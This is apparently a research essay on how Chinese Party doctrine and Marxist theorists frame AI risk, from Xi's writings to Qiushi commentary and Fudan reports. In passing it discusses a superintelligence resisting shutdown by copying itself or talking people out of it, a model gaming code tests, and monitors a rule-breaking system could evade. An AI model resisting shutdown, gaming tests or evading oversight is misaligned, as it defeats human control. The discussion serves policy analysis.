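In Marxism, *dialectics* is the idea that everything contains opposed tendencies, or contradictions, whose conflict drives change. Xi explained the Party's version in a January 2019 *Qiushi* article, included in Lanzhou University's study packet *《求是》杂志 2019 年发表习近平总书记书名文章选编* (2021). He wrote that some of China's contradictions are left over from the past and others arise as old ones are solved. In his account, contradictions build up gradually and then cause a sudden change in kind, and leaders who avoid or conceal them will end up with irreparable losses.

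Much of this would also suit a warning about AI. Some researchers who fear loss of control expect AI's abilities to grow until they cross a threshold, after which the damage could be irreparable. Xi's mention of irreparable losses also weakens the argument that a Marxist must expect the socialist system to correct every harm.

But dialectics does not point to any particular danger. Tang Xiuhua and Yang Yan (2026), in *人工智能时代人的解放的历史机遇、现实挑战与实践路径* ("Human Liberation in the Age of AI"), use it to describe AI as a double-edged sword. The harms they name are new forms of alienated labour, wider social divisions and people becoming less able to act for themselves. In his article, Xi is also optimistic about contradictions, which he thinks will push development forward if leaders handle them properly. Because dialectics can accommodate almost any problem, it makes discussion of extinction acceptable,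 but it cannot explain why anyone would start that discussion.

### The people-centred principle

Marxists describe the aim of communism as people's "free and all-round development". Together with the Party's principle of putting people first (以人为本), this gives officials a reason to object to a machine even when it raises output. *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans"; Wen Ping, 2026) made such an objection in *Qiushi* two days before Xi's speech in Shanghai. Wen Ping is a pen name for commentary in the journal. The essay cites Marx for the view that machines extend human powers and should not become a force that dominates people. It warns that people will no longer be the masters of technology if AI decides who receives information, resources and opportunities in ways the public can neither understand nor question.

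Wen Ping also criticises the belief that technology is "the decisive force", calling it an echo of Western instrumental rationalism. The criticism is surprising in a Party journal, because Xi has said that productive forces are the final cause of all social and political change. The two positions are compatible if people are the most important productive force, as Deng taught.

Xiang Jiuyu of Wuhan University, in *Toward a New Form of Spiritual Civilization Of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), describes a risk of "sovereignty reversal" (主权反转), in which the evolution of machines comes to dominate human development. Xiang attributes the risk to growing dependence on machines, algorithms' control over what people read, and machines' intrusion into human thinking. Xiang's remedies begin with the people-centred principle.

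Xiang and Wen Ping come closer to describing existential risk than their vocabulary suggests. Humanity could permanently lose power over its future without dying out. Both writers describe a way this might begin without a machine seizing control, as people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes that, if outsiders take the *Qiushi* essay at face value, the Party seems to be moving towards a broad idea of human control that includes human judgment and power, whereas Western debates emphasise existential risk from superintelligence. Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it.

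### The claim to foresee and steer

The Party's claim to understand the laws of development can also support warnings. As Bequelin points out, the Party cannot blame the market for what AI does. People will therefore expect it to have foreseen any danger. In January 2026 Xi asked for scientific assessment of technological routes and better "strategic foresight" about frontier technologies, according to CSIS's translation of the Politburo report. In Shanghai that July, he said China was improving its AI rules with "a deep understanding of the trends and logic of AI development".

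At the January session, foresight mainly meant choosing the right industries, and the report mentions danger only as "related risks". The claim to understand AI is also hard to reconcile with the warnings of many scientists about extinction, since their main worry is that nobody yet knows how to control the most advanced systems.

### The precedent of ecological civilisation

Over about thirty years, the Party has already revised its growth-first doctrine to take account of a danger that growth creates, environmental damage. In the early 1980s Party leaders spoke of building "two civilisations", one material and one spiritual. The state made environmental protection a basic policy in that decade and sustainable development a national strategy in the 1990s, but neither was a separate part of the Party's overall plan for building socialism. The plan grew to three parts (economy, politics and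 culture) and then to four when the Party added social policy. The phrase "ecological civilisation" first appeared in a congress report in 2007, and in 2012 the eighteenth congress made it the fifth part of the plan.

Xi explained the new theory in a 2018 speech, which Lanzhou University also reprints from *Qiushi*. He kept the idea of productive forces but widened it, saying that protecting the environment is protecting productive forces, and improving the environment is developing them. In support, he cited Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described how people in Mesopotamia, Greece and Asia Minor cleared forests for farmland and eventually turned the land into desert. Xi added that severe desertification caused the decline of ancient Egypt and Babylon, and that sand now covers Loulan, a once-flourishing civilisation in what is now western China.

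China's leader has taught officials that the way people expand production can bring down a civilisation. Party theorists could adapt this argument to AI without much difficulty. If people are the most active productive force, protecting them from extinction also protects productive forces.

The new theory brought new institutions. After 2012 the leadership told officials that it would no longer judge them by economic growth alone. It adopted more than forty reform plans, sent inspectors from Beijing to the provinces, and began to hold officials responsible for environmental damage. It also set "red lines" for land that needed protection, and in 2018 it created a Ministry of Ecology and Environment. Between 2013 and 2017 the average concentration of fine particles in Beijing's air fell from 89.5 to 58 micrograms per cubic metre. Even so, Xi complained in 2018 that some major cities still discharged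 large amounts of untreated sewage, and that some local leaders had won promotion after inspectors exposed pollution in their areas.

Xi told officials to abandon the old path of polluting first and cleaning up later, but he wanted cleaner growth rather than less growth. The precedent is good evidence that the Party can come to regulate a harmful kind of progress, but weaker evidence that it could decide to forgo a technology altogether.

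### Visible harm and forecasts

Pollution is an imperfect comparison because people could see and smell it where they lived. Xi said in the 2018 speech that smog, foul rivers and rubbish had caused so many complaints that they had become a source of social instability. An AI catastrophe has no victims yet, so nobody is demanding a remedy for one.

Dong Ting, who wrote the Tsinghua CISS commentary on "existential risks" as American terminology, thinks that AI differs even from climate change, which has measurable indicators and a growing scientific consensus. AI is "a blank canvas", and nobody can prove which risk is greatest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that is consistent with this objection. The think tank accepted that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities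 across most tasks, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

The best reply is that ecological civilisation also covers harms that have not happened yet. Xi told officials to plan for environmental dangers before they emerge, to consider the needs of future generations, to cooperate on climate change and to make nuclear safety foolproof. Serious nuclear accidents are rare, and much of the damage from climate change is still to come, but Chinese officials discuss both openly.

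AI risk is also becoming easier to measure. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models. In August 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that several models had crossed a key threshold and that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. Officials can track such figures before a disaster happens, though test results are less persuasive than visible harm such as the smog over Beijing.

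The reply shows that Party doctrine can accommodate a forecast, but it doesn't show that the doctrine can do so in time. The Party fully revised its environmental doctrine only after decades of visible damage, and a revision that late could not undo a permanent loss of control over AI.

### How the concern reached policy

Even if the doctrine had room for concern about existential risk from AI, someone had to introduce that concern. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan traces how it moved from elite scientists into policy. Sheehan studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute.

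Gao Wen led the Politburo's study session on AI in 2018. In 2021, when he was the director of a major AI laboratory, he co-authored a paper about AGI that could repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human intelligence. He and his co-authors wrote that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The same year, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control.

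ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the subject much more prominent. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who chaired the committee that wrote the norms, joined foreign colleagues in writing a paper that mentioned human extinction. The same month, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeated the norms' language about human control. In July 2024 a plenum of the Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety.

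Sheehan thinks scientists could have this influence because academics fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese executives do less than their American counterparts to shape public debate. As evidence of what the plenum meant by safety, he notes that the sentence appears in a passage on public safety, among measures on disaster relief, food and drugs, and biological hazards. The plenum dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section, so censorship was probably not the concern. Sheehan added in an interview that some of the official explanations used terms that had previously referred to large industrial accidents (Colville 2024, *How China Thinks About AI Safety*). A study guide to the plenum, edited by Xi and three other senior leaders, again linked AI safety to national security, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

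Sheehan's evidence is weakest on what the leaders believe. When asked how well the leaders understand AI, he told Colville that "we don't really know" and that outsiders have to infer it from whom they listen to. One official explanation of the plenum mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations but not the extreme risks of advanced models. China also had a reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration besides concern about those risks, since its officials feared exclusion from international rule-making.

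Sheehan cautioned that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as they were about safety, and that policy advisers still often repeated the slogan that failure to develop is the greatest threat to security. He expected work on safety to increase alongside the effort to catch up rather than replace it.

### Whether doctrine produced the concern

Sheehan's chronology suggests that doctrine permits existential concern but did not produce it. Computer scientists raised the danger before Party theorists did, using arguments already familiar to researchers abroad. Much of the Chinese technical work built on research at Western universities. The Carnegie Endowment reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions had launched that year. Carnegie credited the association to a group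 of "policy entrepreneurs" and saw it as an example of foreign ideas spreading into a different political system.

Concern about losing control of AI spread after ChatGPT. If doctrine had been the source, the concern should have appeared in Party theory soon after 2019, when Xi discussed both worst cases and AI legislation in one speech. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina, links the stronger official language of 2026 to Chinese models' progress towards the frontier. Bottom-line thinking and dialectics were available throughout, so they cannot explain the timing.

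Doctrine may have contributed more directly to the fear that people will become subordinate to machines. Wen Ping bases this fear on Marx and the Chinese classics, and Xiang bases it on the people-centred principle. Neither argument requires a theory of superintelligence. But the danger they describe comes from human dependence, and they would address it with better laws, ethics reviews and education. A system that resisted correction would require different remedies, and Chinese officials would still have to turn to the computer scientists for those.

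## Marxist theorists on whether the danger lies in capital or in the machine

Chinese Marxists who write about AI start from what Marx wrote about factories, but they disagree over where AI's danger comes from. Some blame capital. They think AI harms people when private owners use it for profit, so a socialist country can avoid the worst harms. Others think a sufficiently advanced AI would be dangerous whoever owned it, which would put China at risk too. The Party can therefore describe loss of control as a problem for other countries only if capital is the whole cause.

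### Marx on machinery

Marx argued in chapter 15 of *Capital* that factory owners buy machines to increase *surplus value*, the value workers produce beyond their wages. Suppose someone works ten hours a day and produces the equivalent of the day's wage in six, leaving four hours unpaid. If machines make food and clothing cheaper, four hours may be enough to cover the wage, and the employer gains six unpaid hours from a working day of the same length. The philosopher John Stuart Mill had doubted that mechanical inventions had ever lightened anyone's toil, and Marx answered that lightening toil was never their purpose under capitalism.

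Marx had gone further in his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, the *Grundrisse*. One passage, known since the early 1960s as *The Fragment on Machines*, contrasts a hand tool, which depends on the worker's skill, with an automatic factory, where the machine has the skill and the worker watches it to prevent interruptions. Marx described such a factory as an automaton with "mechanical and intellectual organs", in which workers are merely its conscious links.

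A machine contains the past work of the people who made it. Marx called this past work *objectified labour*, and he called the work people are doing now *living labour*. In the factory, he wrote, objectified labour confronts living labour as "the power which rules it". This is a case of *alienation*, in which people's own products and abilities face them as something foreign. People developed the science that makes the machine run, but the worker at the machine does not understand that science and experiences it as the machine's power.

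The passage also contains the phrase *general intellect*, by which Marx meant a society's accumulated knowledge. A reader today could mistake it for a forecast of artificial general intelligence. In the sentence quoted in *General Intellect*, an article in the journal Krisis, Marx wrote that this knowledge had become a direct force of production. He used the English words in a German text, and *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, in Radical Philosophy, connects them with British campaigns for popular education in the 1820s. Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, argues that admirers have made too much of the phrase and that the passage is mainly about fixed capital, meaning the machines and buildings that an owner uses repeatedly.

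Marx wrote that the machine has "a soul of its own" in the mechanical laws that act through it, but he did not think it wanted anything. In his view, the machine dominated workers on the owner's behalf, and only because it was capital. He added that machinery would still be useful once it stopped being capital, and would eventually benefit people by reducing the work they have to do. Marxists have therefore long had a theory of how machines can dominate people without having purposes of their own, and of how a change of ownership ends that domination.

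### Capital as the source of danger

Wang Shuixing, in *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society*, applies this theory to AI almost unchanged. Wang begins with a remark in *Capital* that workers needed time to learn to attack capital's use of machines instead of the machines themselves. Wang likewise distinguishes AI from its application, and argues that AI "may pose existential risks to humanity" if it is applied according to the "logic of capital" (the endless pursuit of profit).

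Most of the harm Wang Shuixing describes is social. Companies replace workers with machines, the displaced workers cannot afford what the machines produce, and society falls into continuous crisis. Inequality grows, class conflict may intensify, and capitalism exhausts the natural environment. These disasters would differ from the loss of control that AI safety researchers describe because people would be harming one another at every stage.

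In one sentence of the article, Wang goes further, writing that AI began as a problem about knowledge but will soon become one that may endanger humanity's very existence. The English version is an unofficial translation issued under the name of the Marxism Research Network, but the translator did not exaggerate. The same sentence appears in Chinese in a paper by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng, discussed below, where the key phrase is 危及人类自身存在, "endanger humanity's own existence". Yang links the idea to another philosopher, Zhao Tingyang, who was writing about superintelligent machines, whereas Wang uses it to warn about capitalism.

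A Party theorist can therefore use the term "existential risk" freely if capitalists cause the risk. Wang is much more reassuring about socialism. The article argues that algorithms carry the intentions of the people who design them, so in a socialist society they are "integrated with the collective will of the people" and protect humanity's long-term interests. It also argues that people who say they fear AI really fear its malicious use or its excessive use for profit, and that AI surpassing people at some tasks means about as much as "a bulldozer winning an Olympic gold medal in weightlifting".

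This reassurance is conditional. Wang Shuixing writes that people will remain the subjects of labour as long as AI's work and human work are not equivalent and interchangeable. But Wang also writes that AI can replace general mental labour as well as physical labour, and that only creative work is decisive for human freedom. The condition becomes harder to meet each time AI learns to do work that had seemed creative.

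In *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, Lan Yang judges technology on a material scale, which measures how much it adds to productive forces, and a scale of human relations, which measures whether it helps people develop freely. Lan argues that AI under capitalism scores well on the first scale and badly on the second, because a few companies own the data and use algorithms to watch and exploit workers. Under socialism, in Lan's view, AI can score well on both, since public ownership and the aim of common prosperity direct it towards everyone's interests.

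(Lan's article exists in English in another unofficial translation, which dates Xi's April 2025 Politburo session on AI to 2015. It is safer to rely on the general argument than on the exact words.)

Lan quotes Marx and Engels on how people's own product can become a power above them, "eluding our control, thwarting our expectations, and bringing to naught our calculations". The passage resembles warnings in AI safety papers, and it shows that the idea of people losing control of something they have made is entirely orthodox Marxism. Lan, however, attributes this loss of control to private property and sees a better social system as the remedy.

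Lan also argues that although AI itself may come to resemble people in how it reasons and behaves, it is "essentially simulated intelligence", a data-driven computing system that cannot truly understand existence or needs. Lan concludes that humanity is fully capable of leading AI's development and has no reason for excessive worry. *审思与扬弃* ("Reflection and Sublation"), a 2026 Chinese journal article, similarly describes what people call AI's intelligence as a set of computable attributes that humans have given it.

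This may be right about the nature of AI, but it doesn't show whether people can control it. A chess program can beat grandmasters without understanding what it is to lose. Simulated planning could likewise be enough for a system to evade its operators, because evasion depends on what the system does. Lan seems to accept part of this, because the article ends by calling for clear limits on research and development and a stronger ability to control AI and predict its risks.

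Chinese Marxist journals have also published this argument from foreign scholars. In May 2026 the Journal of Jishou University published a translation of Federico Cugurullo's *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a Marxist critique of the alignment problem. Cugurullo is a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, and his translator, Pan Jinqian, is a doctoral student at a school of Marxism in Shandong. Cugurullo calls the belief that AI is escaping human control a myth that arises when people treat software as human and independent. In his view, the problem is that a few powerful groups control AI tightly and make decisions about it undemocratically.

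The first half of this argument suits a Party theorist better than the second. Cugurullo wants citizens to take part in politics so that they can direct AI's development or stop it from the start, and he cites research on state-steered smart cities in China as well as on American companies. If the problem is that a few people decide for everyone, a ruling party can cause it as easily as a board of directors can.

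Cugurullo is right that talk of runaway machines can distract people from asking who is in charge. But the two dangers can occur together, because a few executives or officials might have complete authority over an AI system and still be unable to predict what it will do.

### A Marxist case for alignment

Wang Yaqi, who teaches at a school of Marxism in Shandong, blames capital but still takes the machine seriously. Her 2026 article *基于马克思的"机器体系"叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系* ("Building a New Human-Machine Relationship on Marx's Account of the Machine System") devotes several pages to Marx's notebooks and concludes that the machine's "soul" came from capital. Wang then applies the same criticism to companies that profit from people's data.

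But she writes that nobody can derive the characteristics of today's AI directly from the machines of Marx's time, which replaced muscle and had almost nothing to do with thought. AI can learn, plan and solve problems with some independence. She says people who fear its evolution worry less about unemployment than about AI as a whole escaping human control and turning against people. They fear this because nobody can see clearly how AI's knowledge grows or predict what it will discover on its own.

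In a Marxist journal article, Wang Yaqi cites a warning by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, that misaligned systems could take power from humanity or even cause its extinction. She calls it urgent to turn alignment from an abstract principle into testable engineering standards, and says that China should firmly restrain AI whose risks are unacceptable. She also praises the structural advantages of Chinese socialism.

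She thinks talk of silicon life replacing carbon life exaggerates the threat, and she looks forward to people and AI living in partnership, with some limited emotional understanding between them. Still, her article is good evidence that the doctrine allows more than Wang Shuixing and Lan take from it. She comes to alignment by admitting that Marx's analysis has a limit, and a university lecturer writing in a provincial journal can admit that more easily than a member of the Central Committee can.

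### The *Qiushi* article

Wen Ping's July 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, which has the most political authority of the Chinese texts discussed here, takes neither side. Like Lan, it starts from the premise that AI remains 物化劳动 and an extension of human intellect, no matter how refined the algorithm, how large the computing cluster or how complex the model. The Chinese term is a standard equivalent for Marx's "objectified labour", the past work stored in a machine, but the English version translates the term as "materialized labor", which hides the reference.

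The premise covers every AI that anyone could build. The essay defines AI by its origin in human work rather than by what it does, so no test result or new ability could show that a system had stopped being a tool.

Wen Ping evidently thinks technology has begun to stop being a tool. The essay's translated title uses "remain", but the Chinese verb, 成为, usually means "become", and the text refers to letting technology *return* to its place as a tool. Marx's idea of alienation explains how technology can be entirely a human product and still end up ruling people.

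Wen Ping warns of 人的主体性消解, the dissolution of human subjectivity. A *subject* is someone who judges and acts, while an object is acted on. Wen Ping asks whether people will give up independent judgment and submit to an algorithm's predictions, and whether human work will shrink to labelling data for machines. In private life, people start to describe their own growth in parameters, see one another as user profiles, and weigh affection by what they put in and get out, and society becomes "a giant testing ground for algorithmic optimization".

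The essay uses Chinese classics to describe a healthy relationship. The *Book of Changes* distinguishes the Way (道), which has no physical form, from implements (器), which do. Implements are useful when the Way governs them, but if they take its place, the Way is lost. Confucius taught that a gentleman is not a vessel, a thing with a single use. On this reading, people who let themselves become instruments give up something more important than efficiency.

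Wen Ping never mentions capital in the essay and blames the Western habit of measuring everything by efficiency. But Wen does not claim that socialism protects people from this habit, and proposes measures for China: laws on data, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation, ethics reviews at every stage of a product's life, more responsibility for companies, and better public understanding of AI. A reader could conclude that Chinese people are already at risk of becoming objects of computation. Wang Shuixing and Lan say this much less readily.

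The essay does not consider an AI system that conceals what it is doing, resists correction or pursues a goal its developers did not intend. It opens by asking whether technology serves people or people submit to technology, and in both cases people decide, well or badly, what role AI will have. Even the passage about AI holding power over information, resources and opportunities describes a public that cannot understand or question the system, and does not address whether the system's operators could still direct it.

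This omission follows from the premise that AI is only stored human labour. On that premise, AI has no aims, and people must have handed over any power it gains. Wen Ping is certainly thinking about who rules whom, since the essay uses one word, 主宰, both for the dominating force that machines must not become and for the master that human beings must always be. But its remedies would help only where people obey AI too readily, and would do much less to control an AI that disobeyed.

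### The older dispute over thinking machines

Marxist philosophers in the Soviet Union attacked *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, in the early 1950s, and in 1954 an official philosophical dictionary called it a reactionary pseudoscience. Some of the criticism concerned the machine itself, arguing that an electronic calculator could not think because thought belonged to the human brain and developed through social life. Other criticism was directed at capital. A 1953 article in the leading Soviet philosophy journal, signed "Materialist", accused American capitalists of dreaming of factories run by a giant computer, with no workers and so no strikes.

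The campaign did not last. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes how the same journal published a defence of cybernetics in 1955 by three scientists with experience of military computing. By 1961 the Soviet party's programme recommended wide use of cybernetics in the economy.

Cai Zixing, an engineer who has written about the history of Chinese AI, recalls that Soviet criticism discouraged research in China during the 1950s. After China fell out with Moscow, he says, Chinese critics dismissed the Soviet reversal as revisionism. Research revived after the 1978 science conference at which Deng restored scientists' standing, and philosophers could again discuss in print whether a machine might think. The record of what Chinese journals published in the 1970s and 1980s is thin, and it does not show that the Party ever adopted an official answer to that question.

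The Soviet case suggests that theories about what machines cannot do are among the easier parts of doctrine to change. Soviet philosophers had said their view of thought followed from materialism, but they dropped or softened it once the state needed computers. Chinese theorists who now call AI mere simulation could do the same.

### The case for treating AI as a new agent

Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI and an Ontological Analysis"), rejects the premise that AI is always a tool. Yang is a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, and the paper appeared in Social Sciences in China, one of the country's most prestigious journals. Yang thinks there will be breaks in AI's development, when it stops being a tool and becomes an agent that knows and acts. The paper argues against the belief that today's AI will develop smoothly into general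 intelligence and then superintelligence while remaining a better and better tool.

Yang argues that the slogan that AI is an auxiliary tool states how things ought to be, but people mistake it for a description of how they are. The same objection applies to the *Qiushi* essay, published eight months later. One can agree that technology should always serve people and still ask whether a particular system does.

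The difference between a tool and an agent is clearest when someone wants to switch it off. People can simply throw away a broken hammer, but Yang suggests that a superintelligent system might respond to the prospect of shutdown by freezing and waiting, copying itself to continue elsewhere, or talking people out of the decision. Yang also imagines a better outcome, in which a system that took humanity as its highest end would shut itself down when asked. The paper discusses the possibility that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and it argues that philosophers should study superintelligence as something real, not as a product of science fiction or anxiety.

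Parts of the argument are weak. Yang takes unexpected abilities in AI as a sign that machines may develop consciousness and become subjects. The example is RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls a robot and can work out which nearby object would serve as a hammer. This shows some ability to reason about objects, but it is poor evidence of consciousness. The shutdown argument doesn't need consciousness anyway, since a system could resist being switched off just because that would stop it from completing its task. Oddly for a warning, the paper ends by comparing humanity with Abraham, who trusted God when told to sacrifice his son, and suggesting that people facing superintelligence may have no choice but to trust it unconditionally.

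Yang describes the paper as speculation about the future and draws mostly on European philosophers such as Heidegger and Kierkegaard, so the paper is not a Marxist theory of superintelligence. But its publication shows that a leading state journal will print a discussion of human extinction that does not blame capitalism.

Yang and colleagues developed the argument in a July 2026 report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), which they presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai two days after *Qiushi* published Wen Ping's essay. The English summary by CGAIG (2026), the Fudan governance centre that co-released the report, lists twelve writers and a panel of advisers that includes scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the national electronics standards institute. Yang and colleagues call the tool view popular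 but short-termist and harmful, because it leads people to overlook risks that ordinary tools do not have. They say AI is starting to reshape productive forces and relations of production as a new *subject*. Deng and Xi, by contrast, put human labourers first among the productive forces.

The report's main term, 存在论风险, means *ontological* risk, a change in how people exist, and its examples include new ways of living alongside intelligent systems. Extinction would be one such change, but the term is much broader than "existential risk". The English summary could therefore give the wrong impression when it describes the danger as "existential spherical risks". The "sphere" comes from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who thinks that relationships form enclosed spaces that shape the people inside them. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with an American man who became emotionally attached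 to Google's Gemini chatbot and died by suicide, after which his father sued the company. They argue that the danger developed within the relationship and that assessing the software alone would miss it.

Their remedy is a contract between people and machines. Software would monitor an AI system for moral conflicts by comparing how well it and a reference model predict each new input. When the accumulated gap passed a set threshold, the system would stop acting by itself. Incompatible commands, such as "save a life" and "protect privacy", would be marked as both in force, and a committee of philosophers, lawyers, scientists and members of the public would decide between them. Their decision would become a new rule for the system. The target is to catch at least 90% of such conflicts.

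This design might help a cooperative system that meets an unfamiliar dilemma. It would be less useful against a system that knowingly broke its rules, since the situation would not be unfamiliar to it. Yang and colleagues also contradict themselves about who makes the final decision. In one chapter the human committee does, but in another a superintelligence gets a vote equal to a human's when the contract is revised, on the grounds that the stronger side would have no reason to keep a contract imposed by the weaker side. They thereby accept that people would no longer be in control. They concede in their conclusion that a confined superintelligence would soon escape, and that one bound by a contract could reinterpret every line.

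The report says that its approach to AI ethics ultimately serves the goal of making China a science and technology power, and it does not treat its warnings as a reason to slow China down. It sorts ethical problems by whether they hinder innovation, are compatible with it or promote it. It puts alignment in the second group, among problems that engineers can solve without slowing progress much. The report drops the idea of AI as a tool but keeps the Party's purpose for developing it, so accepting that purpose does not require seeing AI as a tool.

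### Would a socialist developer avoid misalignment?

A thought experiment can test the capital argument. Suppose a publicly owned laboratory earns no profit, wants to benefit everyone, and trains AI by the same methods as private companies. It cannot program a model directly to "serve the people", so it has the model learn from a vast amount of text, then rewards it for answers that human graders or automatic tests score highly. The model learns whatever earns high scores, which may differ from what the laboratory wanted. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests may learn to recognise the tests and produce the expected answers without solving the problem.

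The difficulty in this process comes from the gap between what people intend and what they can measure, regardless of who owns the laboratory. That gap was common in socialist economies. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured output in tons. The factories had no capitalist owners, but they still did what the plan rewarded instead of what the planners wanted.

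Wang Shuixing's argument fails here because it assumes that an algorithm carries its designers' intentions, so good intentions produce good algorithms. That was a reasonable assumption about a spinning machine, whose makers specified every part. Developers of modern AI choose the training method and the data, but training produces the system's behaviour, and they often discover what the system can do only afterwards. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has likewise said that superintelligence would be unlike any earlier tool.

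A better reply from defenders of the capital argument is that ownership sets the pace and incentives of development. Misalignment may be a technical problem, but companies decide how much time to spend on it. A company that has to satisfy investors and beat its rivals has reasons to release a system before it understands it, and to keep quiet about failures. A public laboratory could test for longer, share what went wrong and cancel a dangerous project without going bankrupt. Lan makes this point more generally, saying that socialism can overcome the blindness and profit-seeking of technological development. If careful work makes misalignment less likely, ownership matters even though it does not cause the problem.

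How far this reply helps China depends on whether Chinese developers are free from these pressures. Alibaba, one of the largest, is a listed company with shareholders. Lan and Wang Shuixing both describe an economy that contains private capital, which the state must encourage as well as restrain. Wang also writes of promoting the innovative development of "intelligent capital". By their own account, the logic of capital operates in China's AI industry, and the state has to regulate it.

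The Party's belief that technological opportunities soon pass also gives the state a reason for haste that has nothing to do with profit. In *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (2026), Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister with a research post at Fudan, reports the hopes of a minority of Chinese economists who take Marx seriously. These economists hold that only human labour creates value, so a capitalist economy that automates everything destroys its own source of profit. They argue that China can push automation to its logical conclusion because its state does not have to fear falling profits. They mean this as praise, but it implies that public ownership could remove a constraint on automation, since a government with the money to wait can also continue when a private company would have run out.

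Varoufakis also questions whether the Chinese state would share the gains from automation or whether an elite would use AI to enrich itself. This returns to Cugurullo's question about who decides. Public ownership makes AI developers more careful only if someone can hold the owners' representatives to account when they take risks.

Even a cautious public laboratory would have competitors. Wang Shuixing expects capitalism and socialism to exist side by side for a long time. If an American company lost control of a superintelligent system, socialist ownership of China's laboratories would not protect people in China. Wang proposes building a "community with a shared future for humanity", Xi's phrase for a cooperative international order. In practice, that would mean the Chinese government negotiating limits on AI with capitalist countries long before the revolution that is supposed to remove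 the danger.

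## The view that interests, more than ideology, explain the safety language

The Party's teaching on security and worst cases was in place by 2019, but Chinese officials' strongest warnings about AI date from 2026. Some observers think the Party's interests explain these warnings better than its ideology does. They think officials choose which dangers to stress for practical reasons and then find approved phrases to describe them.

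These observers point to different interests. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, thinks "safety" mostly means the Party's hold on power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China and Johanna Costigan of DigiChina stress China's bid for influence in developing countries. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks officials began to worry once Chinese models were nearly as capable as the best American ones.

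Party doctrine is the same for every ministry, and it changes slowly. If it determined how officials talk about AI, their warnings would be similar and would change mainly when the doctrine did. If interests matter more, the warnings should vary with the official's job, the audience and recent events.

### Safety as the Party's own safety

In July 2025, Colville argued against a belief he saw spreading among Western researchers and AI companies, that China had come to share their fears. He attributed this belief to Sheehan, Sheehan's Carnegie colleague Scott Singer, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Singer cited a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. It proposed a system for testing models, and Singer saw in it a "strong similarity" to international thinking about catastrophic risks.

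Colville answered that the companies already had an official definition of a safe model. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released standards under which developers filter their training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated every month. The standards list 31 main risks, some of which would be familiar to developers anywhere, but the first are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards, and Colville infers that they probably understood the pledge in the same way.

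The China Media Project also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI named no programmes and praised the government's cultural policy. Alibaba's model suggested programmes, some of them government-sponsored.

This is good evidence about the standards but weaker evidence about the pledge. A company can test for forbidden opinions because the regulator demands it, and also test for dangerous abilities because its engineers are worried. A chatbot's refusal to discuss Uyghur culture shows that censorship works, but not whether anyone has checked how the same model behaves when people try to shut it down.

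Colville accepts that scientists on both sides are right to discuss catastrophic risks. But he points out that some Western writers on AI safety count censorship by authoritarian governments as a catastrophic risk, so the censorship that helps a model pass the Chinese tests might also make it unsafe.

If Colville is right, officials will probably list threats to the regime before other dangers of AI, even those that could kill more people. Bottom-line thinking alone would not give them a reason to do this, because it means preparing for the worst case, whoever the victims might be.

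### Chen Yixin's September 2026 article

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of this kind on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the internet regulator's magazine. His article's title translates as "Build a Comprehensive Security Barrier for AI and Promote Its Sound and Orderly Development". Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) ("Minister of State Security Chen Yixin Writes on AI Governance") reproduces the opening, in which he calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. He asks for faster work on a system to prevent and control AI's security risks.

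Chen then sets out Xi's statements on AI under eight headings, which the translator David Cowhig has put into English. The first heading covers AI's strategic importance. Under the second, in the version by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, innovation is "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". The Chinese text of Chen's six risks appears in the financial site JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks"). He gives them in this order:

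1. AI affects political security. More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict at little cost.
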